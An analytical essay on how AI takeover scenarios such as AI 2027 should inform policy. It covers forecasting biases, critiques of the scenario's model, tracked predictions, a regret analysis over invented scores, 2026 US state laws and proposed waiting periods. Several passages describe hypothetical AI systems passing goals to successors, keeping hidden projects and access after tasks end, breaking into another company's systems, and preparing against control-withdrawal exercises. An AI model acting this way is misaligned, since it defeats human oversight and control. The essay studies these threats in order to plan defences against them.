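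The research speed-up was the most informative of these signs. When METR published its estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, Lifland and colleagues found it was five months ahead of the scenario. Without the scenario, the estimate would still have been striking, but nobody could have said what it was ahead of. However, the speed-up wouldn't show whether the systems doing the research had dangerous goals.

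Governments could decide in advance how they would respond to such signs. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning. Military planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and a story gives them enough detail to practise. An AI company could likewise practise responding to a call from another company reporting that the AI company's agents had broken into its systems. Staff would learn whether anyone knew who was allowed to stop a training run, and whether the people on duty could tell which agents were involved.

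Such exercises don't show how likely the event is. If players in 25 games usually chose to race ahead, that would be some evidence of how people behave in games about AI, but real leaders would have different information and much more to lose. Practice can also prepare people for the wrong event, such as a single agent escaping when the real attack involves hundreds.

### Why detail persuades

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a broader claim that it includes, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* describes several experiments on it, most of them by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The cuts seemed typical of Reagan, so adding them made the combination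 seem more like him.

Experts make the same mistake. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a suspension after an invasion is only one way a suspension could happen. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction.

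People also commit the fallacy when there is no story. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked people to bet on one of three sequences appearing somewhere in 20 rolls.

| Sequence | Chance of starting at any particular roll |
|---|---|
| Red, green, red, red, red | 0.8% |
| Green, red, green, red, red, red | 0.5% |
| Green, red, red, red, red, red | 0.3% |

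The second sequence is the first with an extra green roll at the beginning, so it can never appear without the first. But 65% of people bet on the second, probably because it has the most green rolls and the die is mostly green.

A reader might give takeover a 10% chance, then read *AI 2027* and think there is a 15% chance of a takeover that begins inside an AI company. At least one of those numbers has to change, but logic doesn't determine which. The story may have misled the reader, or it may have reminded them of a route they had overlooked, in which case the 10% was too low. Some of the forecasters in 1982 may also have overlooked a route, since the group that wasn't told about Poland had to think of reasons for a diplomatic crisis on its own.

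In the related *unpacking effect*, people usually give a category a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Tversky and Derek Koehler tested this in 1994 by asking people about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States.

| Category | Judged as a whole | Total when people judged its parts | Approximate true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
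| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Listing specific causes of death raised people's total estimates in both cases. This made the estimates more accurate for natural causes, such as heart disease and cancer, but less accurate for unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide.

So a list of ways AI could take over is likely to raise people's estimates even if it contains no new evidence. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance might look at ten separate routes, give each at least 2%, and arrive at a total of at least 20%. This could also change survey results. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. If the survey had divided that category into five named scenarios, respondents would probably have given them more than 20% in total.

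These experiments weren't about AI, and they don't show how large the effect would be for takeover. A direct test could give some readers a general argument, others the same argument as a story, and a third group several stories with different endings, then ask everyone to estimate the same probability. The third group would be especially interesting because vivid details should make a story in which people keep control seem more likely, just as much as they do for a story in which people lose it.

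### Did *AI 2027* need more than one story?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He respected its writers and shared their worry that the world isn't ready for superintelligence, but he thought they used narrative technique where they needed evidence. They gave no probabilities for other possible futures. He compared the scenario's effect on readers to an experiment in which people judged a politically active woman called Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

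He also complained that each AI system in the story is much better than the last, with little explanation of how anyone built it. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on computer-generated data. Such data works well for mathematics but is much harder to produce for questions about war or trade, where nobody can check the answers.

Marcus then made a rough calculation. If the story depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the chance that all of them happen is:

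0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 1 in 26 billion

He said the 5% was generous. But the developments are clearly not independent, because a company that has an excellent AI researcher is much more likely to get a better one. Suppose the first development has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all eight is then about 0.4%, roughly 100 million times higher. Both figures cover only this exact story, and a takeover could happen in many other ways.

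Marcus's complaint about missing alternatives is stronger. Kokotajlo and colleagues said at the start that they were describing one of many possible futures, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Marcus praised their appendix, which gave a range of forecasts for when AI would reach superhuman coding ability, but it covered only that step. The scenario vividly describes an AI takeover but gives no probability that the AI would turn against people, or that it would win if it did.

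Even the date in the title misled people. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their *modal* (most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and 48% later or never. Their most likely year is 2027, but they think there is a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

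### A curve that runs out of time

The most detailed criticism of the forecast behind the story came from a computational physicist who worked through its code in 2025. Part of the forecast extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two possibilities. In one, the length doubles at a steady rate. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for *n* doublings is:

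4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches but never exceeds 45 months. On this curve, in less than four years, AI will therefore be able to complete tasks of any length, even a trillion years. The table shows how little the other assumptions matter. It uses 167 working hours per month and 2,000 per year, and leaves out a separate adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Starting task length | Length needed for superhuman coding | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
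|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 billionths of a second | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The forecast's two main forecasters set thresholds of 1.5 months and 10 years, the lengths in the middle rows of its range. These differ by a factor of about 80, but on the faster curve this changes the date by only eight months. An AI that could barely do anything would reach superhuman coding only 16 months later than one that could already work for 15 minutes.

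A curve like this could still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, and the forecasters switched to a different method once AI reached their threshold. But the 10% strongly affected the result, and the original model treated it as certain. The physicist found the arguments for it weak. One argument was that companies had started releasing models sooner after training them. If so, progress inside the companies had been slower than the release dates suggested, which is a reason to expect less acceleration.

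Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out. He disagreed with parts of it but agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and an updated model allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had written that extrapolating task lengths had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what length, if any, would correspond to a fully automated coder, and people who disagreed about the curve's shape could get vastly different dates. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the companies' revenue.

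The forecasters responded well to criticism, which was possible because they had published their code. The episode also shows how a story can hide a weak calculation, since few readers who remembered Agent-4 would have known that its arrival date depended partly on an assumed 10%.

### How the predictions have fared

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote a story in 2021 about the years to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted AI models reasoning in writing, $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Collier (2026) interviewed him about the story in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo and his colleagues say it also got many things wrong. One success can't show that detailed scenarios usually work, especially since people pay more attention to forecasters who have already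 had one.

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress over the same recent period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

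A year after *AI 2027* came out, *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* divided its claims into 53 predictions. It rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only starting to emerge, and it was too early to test 9. One could fairly say either that about half were doing well, counting the first three groups, or that only about a quarter had been confirmed.

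MIT Technology Review did its own check of the scenario in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine found it largely right about the leading companies' revenue, data centre spending, electricity use, coding and hacking, but much less accurate about how society would react. Kokotajlo said it felt "roughly on track".

The misses are more useful if we separate those that affect only the date from those that affect how the story works.

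| In the scenario | What happened | What the error affects |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a leading coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | The date |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October | The date |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The gap was 0–2 months in early 2026 | How one company's AI could dominate |
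| An AI as good at hacking as Agent-2 arrives in early 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year early | The date, and the order of events |
| The stock market rises 30%, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Neither had happened by December 2026 | How society responds |

Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves reported the smaller gap between companies. The gap matters more than the coding score because the story centres on one company whose AI gets far enough ahead to decide what happens. If several companies reach the same level within weeks of each other, a takeover would have to involve several AI systems, or one that acts extremely quickly.

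The story's mistake about hacking also goes beyond timing. In the story, dangerous abilities arrive together with general ones, as each new agent improves on the last. The tracker's creator thinks that in reality, risks have been arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. If that continues, people could face serious harm from AI that is nowhere near able to take over, and they might respond in ways the story doesn't include.

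The missing economic effects are harder to interpret. James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, says that predictions about the models have been good but that the promised productivity gains haven't appeared. The gains may be late, or regulation and other obstacles may slow AI down much more than the story assumes, which would give people longer to respond.

The successful predictions about revenue, coding scores and electricity use provide little evidence about whether AI will take over, because someone who expected fast progress and lasting human control would have predicted nearly the same figures. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and others, puts the chance of automated research producing a "fast year" for AI by the end of 2027 at 26%, but the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at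 only 6%.

The decisive events in *AI 2027* mostly happen in private, inside a company and the government. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review warned that companies may stop releasing their best models if those models become more valuable as internal tools than as products. Outsiders might then be unable to repeat this check for the part of the scenario that matters most for takeover.

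## How should decisions use general arguments and scenarios together?

Companies and governments have to make rules about AI before anyone knows which scenario, if any, is right. Sam Clarke proposed sorting arguments from general to specific, and he and Rohin Shah debated what each kind is good for.

Clarke thought the strongest reason to work on AI was the fairly general one that it could transform the world this century. Introductions to the subject usually began with a more specific scenario, such as a misaligned AI that improves itself until nobody can stop it, which could put off newcomers who found it implausible.

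Shah agreed that the general argument was more likely to be correct, but thought it offered little help in finding a solution. For example, someone who hears only that the climate is in trouble, probably because of people, has a reason to worry but no idea what to do. If they learn that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, they can consider emitting less, removing the gases from the atmosphere, or cooling the planet in some other way.

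The claim about greenhouse gases is a threat model rather than a scenario, because it identifies a cause but includes no dates, storms or flooded cities. Choosing a remedy for AI takeover may not require a complete scenario either. Scenarios are more useful for checking whether a remedy is good enough, such as when a city decides how high to build a sea wall.

Clarke suggested separating the question of why people should care about AI from the question of what they should do if they care. Shah replied with an imaginary conversation in which Alice, an AI safety researcher, tells Bob that very capable AI will probably arrive within a century and have a huge impact. Bob is convinced, and starts to worry about AI that discriminates against people of colour and about countries racing to put AI in their armies. Alice then tells him to work on training AI with human feedback, so that it pursues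 the goals people intended.

None of the reasons that convinced Bob support this advice. Given those reasons, he should probably be campaigning against military AI. Shah thought Alice had tricked Bob by getting him to agree to the modest claim that AI will matter a great deal, then acting as if he had accepted the much bolder claim that unintended goals are the problem to solve.

Clarke accepted that people who are convinced by a particular danger should work on it. He explained that the opening argument should be so general that it doesn't suggest any remedy, and that people should then think carefully about what could go wrong. Shah had already said that a general argument can be a good reason to look for a specific one, just as unexplained warming would be a reason to look for its cause. So they largely agreed that people should first care about the risk, then find the mechanism, and then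 act.

Policy can go wrong in the same way as Alice's advice. A legislator might accept that AI could take control and so vote to require safety tests before a model's public release. But in *AI 2027* the takeover begins inside the company, with a model the public has never used. The tests might be worthwhile for other reasons, but they wouldn't address the danger that persuaded the legislator.

### Choosing without a forecast

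In 1982, Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. Researchers at RAND were arguing over computer models of combat, and the fleet's voyage left them about two months to settle the argument before the battle. Those who distrusted the models challenged their colleagues to predict the outcome, but the colleagues refused because they thought the models were for insight, not prediction. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, later argued that the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring.

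Lempert and others developed *robust decision-making* for choices where people can't agree on how likely different futures are. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes look for near-term actions that make sense across a vast range of plausible futures and can often be adjusted later. Planners usually settle the probabilities first and then work out which option is best on average.

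The planners start with a few options and test each one against as many possible futures as they can. They look for what the failures have in common, improve the options and test them again. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes the aim as satisfactory results in as many scenarios as possible, which may mean giving up the best result in the most likely one.

An early study used this method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. The researchers' model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technology would get cheaper. They chose 1,611 futures that matched the record from 1950 to 2000 but had emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. A combination of taxes and subsidies, both adjusted as new information arrived, performed well across these futures.

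There is no historical data on AI takeover, so analysts have to imagine the futures and guess the numbers. The method can still show which guesses affect the decision.

### Four measures in four futures

Suppose a government is considering four measures: requiring companies to report incidents, testing models before public release, requiring companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and supporting many competing developers. It doesn't know whether AI will improve quickly or slowly, or whether the danger will come from one system or many.

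The table shows how many percentage points each measure takes off the chance of takeover. All the numbers are invented, and a negative number means that the measure makes takeover more likely. The number in brackets is the *regret*, which is how much worse the measure does than the best one on the list for that future:

regret = best score in that future − this measure's score

| Measure | Fast, one system | Fast, many | Slow, one system | Slow, many | Largest regret |
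|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 2 (10) | 4 (5) | 8 (4) | 12 (0) | 10 |
| Tests before public release | 1 (11) | 3 (6) | 5 (7) | 8 (4) | 11 |
| A wait before building the next model | 12 (0) | 9 (0) | 6 (6) | 5 (7) | 7 |
| Support for many developers | 3 (9) | −4 (13) | 12 (0) | −2 (14) | 14 |

Incident reports help most when people have years to learn from them. Tests before release do little about a fast takeoff inside a company, while the wait slows the takeoff directly. Supporting many developers could stop one AI from pulling far ahead, but if the danger comes from many systems, that support would add more systems and give each company a stronger reason to hurry.

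Waiting has a smaller worst-case regret than the other options, so a government that mainly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake would choose it. Someone who was sure that one system would slowly pull ahead would choose to support many developers. Relying on that scenario would risk the worst mistake in the table, even if the scenario were detailed and well argued.

### A fifth future

Now add a future in which a less careful developer, perhaps in another country, ignores the wait and overtakes the companies that observe it.

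| Measure | Score in the fifth future | Regret in the fifth future | Largest regret in four futures | Largest regret in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Tests before public release | 2 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| A wait before building the next model | −8 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Support for many developers | 5 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The wait falls from first place to third, and incident reporting becomes the safest choice even though it works no better than before.

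This rule counts a remote possibility as heavily as a likely one, so it is worth asking how likely the fifth future would have to be to change the decision. If the first four are equally likely, the wait takes off 8 points on average and incident reporting takes off 6.5. If the fifth future has probability *p*, the averages become:

wait: 8(1 − p) − 8p

incident reporting: 6.5(1 − p) + 3p

These are equal when *p* is 12%. If the careless rival is less likely than that, the wait is still better on average. Two officials who put the chance at 2% and 8% don't have to settle their disagreement, because both would choose the wait.

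Other additions might leave every measure's largest regret unchanged. In a future of gradual disempowerment, for example, the four measures might score 1, 0, 3 and −5, in the order of the table. But regret only compares the measures with each other, and none of them does much good in this future. The government would need to look at the scores themselves to notice the problem, and then think of a new measure.

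It could also combine measures. If their effects simply add up, incident reporting and the wait together take off between 13 and 17 points in the first four futures, but add 5 in the fifth. With this option on the list, its largest regret is 10 and every single measure's is at least 12. (The figure for incident reporting alone rises from 10 to 12, because regret depends on what else is available.)

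RAND's planners call an assumption *load-bearing* if the plan would fail without it. The wait depends on one such assumption, that every leading developer will observe it. A government could try to keep that true through an international agreement, monitor how far behind the less careful developers are, and end the wait if one gets close. The last rule would protect against the fifth future, but it would give companies a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

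### The laws and proposals of 2026

American states have mostly chosen measures that don't require agreement about how a takeover would happen. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

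California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

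*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the problem these laws address as an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers may get stuck with rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. So the law is partly a way to find out what later laws should contain.

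Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants federal law to go further. He sets out five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Stanton (2026) describes them in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The table compares the assumptions behind the main provisions.

| Provision | Who requires or proposes it | What it assumes about the danger |
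|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All three states | Only that serious harm is possible. Each company chooses its own threat models. |
| Report serious incidents | All three states, and Amodei | Smaller failures come before larger ones, and people can recognise them. |
| Annual outside audits | Illinois | A year is soon enough to notice a problem. |
| Evaluators inside the company with nearly the same access as employees | Amodei | Signs of danger appear inside the developer. |
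| Official tests for loss of control, with power to block a model | Amodei | Testers know which abilities are dangerous, and the AI doesn't hide them. |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps improve later ones | Amodei | AI that speeds up AI research could get out of control, and a delay gives people time to prevent it. |

The provisions near the top need little more than the general argument, while those near the bottom need a threat model. But even incident reporting requires some idea of what to look for. A legal deadline for reporting wouldn't have helped OpenAI's staff when they underestimated the first signs of the agents' message board, because the clock starts only when somebody knows there is something to report. Ziosi says California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident reports.

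Amodei's tests address a gap in the legislator's plan. He would let the government block training and internal use as well as public release, which matters if a takeover could start inside the company. He would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for regular risk reports and independent evaluators, in addition to the published frameworks and test results that California and New York require.

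Liability for harm doesn't need a threat model, because a court can decide afterwards whether a company took reasonable care, whatever went wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take such care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability isn't enough by itself. Takeover is the clearest case, because there might be nobody able to sue. Liability is more useful for the smaller accidents that come first.

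### What the wait assumes

The waiting period depends most on a specific scenario. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies, whose investors want new models quickly. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said this helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, so even a short delay can be useful if people have specific work to do during it.

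*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two". At 2.1 days gained per day of waiting, gaining one year would take a wait of almost six months, and probably longer, since the 60-day wait gained less per day than the 14-day one.

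These figures depend on the model behind them, and an earlier version badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. But they make the disagreement more precise, because someone who thinks the wait would gain more time has to explain why the previous AI model would be much less useful for research.

The right length for the wait also depends on what people need to do during it. METR's team took 11 weeks, or 77 days, to assess how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. A similar investigation of a new model would fit into a 90-day wait, but not one of 14 or 60 days.

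Other critics think no short wait would be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, and thinks the 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If it took six more generations of Claude to reach some critical level of ability, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

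Slowing down helps the driver only if they can see far enough ahead. A car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 90, which could save someone who can see 20 metres ahead but not someone who can see only one. Similarly, slower AI development leaves more time to react if dangerous systems show clear warning signs before they can take over, but it only delays the disaster if they don't.

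Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have a lead that long over China, so a slowdown of that length would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is an adaptive plan in Lempert's sense, because the next step depends on what happens. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits, such as new medicines.

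The general argument can't settle this dispute, since both sides accept that takeover is possible. They disagree about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe and what China would do. People also often disagree about policy because they expect different takeoff speeds. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. To them, a rule designed for a takeoff lasting months would seem burdensome and of little benefit.

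### A procedure

General arguments, threat models and scenarios can each do part of the work in a procedure with six steps.

1. **State the general claim.** For example: "AI systems could come to make the most important decisions, and people might be unable to reverse this." Write down what the claim supports without further detail, which is usually collecting evidence and keeping the ability to stop.
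2. **Choose scenarios that span the three unknowns.** These are the number of systems, the takeoff speed and the deployment context.
3. **Find the steps that the scenarios share.** A measure that blocks a shared step is more likely to be robust than one that blocks a single story.
4. **Name early signs.** Decide in advance what number or event would count, and what people would do about it.
5. **Reserve some probability for unlisted scenarios.** Keep some money and staff free for them as well.
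6. **Revise.** Set a date for this, and also do it whenever one of the signs appears.

There are 12 combinations of one system or many, a fast or slow takeoff, and three places where AI might be in use. Writing a scenario for each would take a long time, but six scenarios are enough to include every pair of features, such as a fast takeoff with AI in government, or many systems with a slow takeoff.

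| Place | Speed and number | What happens | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fast, one system | A model trains its successor within weeks and passes on its own goals. | Research speed doubles again within three months. |
| Developer | Slow, many | Agents based on different models keep a hidden project going for years. | Agents keep access after their tasks end. |
| Economy | Fast, many | AI systems take over whole industries in a few months. | Large companies fail a test of working without AI for a day. |
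| Economy | Slow, one system | One AI gradually becomes the manager of most large companies. | One model makes more than half of big investment decisions. |
| Government | Fast, one system | A country gives a new AI control of its defences during a crisis. | Officials skip tests to save time. |
| Government | Slow, many | Rival armies let their AI systems make more decisions each year. | Commanders approve almost every recommendation within seconds. |

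In all six stories, people give AI systems access or authority and later can't take it back. A robust measure would therefore be to record what each system can control and regularly practise withdrawing that control. This is more specific than "keep humans in control" but doesn't depend on knowing which story is right. It might still fail against a very capable AI that expected the exercise and prepared for it.

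Sarma and colleagues recommend including difficult scenarios, because preparing for them often produces tools that also help in easier ones. They also want forecasts to show how an action would change the outcome. For an official deciding what to do, a forecast that takeover has a 20% chance without regular withdrawal exercises and a 17% chance with them would be much more useful than the 20% figure alone, even if both numbers are rough.

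### Where the procedure can go wrong

Vague precautions can make serious incidents harder to find. Suppose a law told companies to report any "unexpected behaviour", and one record in 10,000 fitted that description. The 481 million records that Anthropic searched would produce about 48,000 reports, and the four break-ins could easily be missed among them. A broad rule can also delay useful products without making anyone safer, and companies may respond with long documents that nobody reads.

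A narrower rule may prepare people only for scenarios they have already heard. The six scenarios in the table all involve AI that developers, businesses or governments have put to work. A chatbot that millions of people came to trust more than their own governments would show none of the early signs. Reserving 20% for unlisted scenarios prepares people for such a case only if it changes what they do. Planners could ask people who didn't help write the scenarios to try to defeat the plan, and give them the time and access to do it properly.

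People can also manipulate the choice of scenarios. In the example with four measures, adding one scenario moved the wait from first place to third. A company that disliked the wait would have a reason to propose that scenario, and a company ahead of its rivals might prefer to leave it out. Calculating how likely the new scenario would have to be to change the ranking makes such manipulation harder to hide, but somebody still has to choose the scores, and nobody can check them against past takeovers.

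The whole process may also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments won't be enough if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. If nobody deliberately slows development, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before Illinois's first audits begin in 2028.
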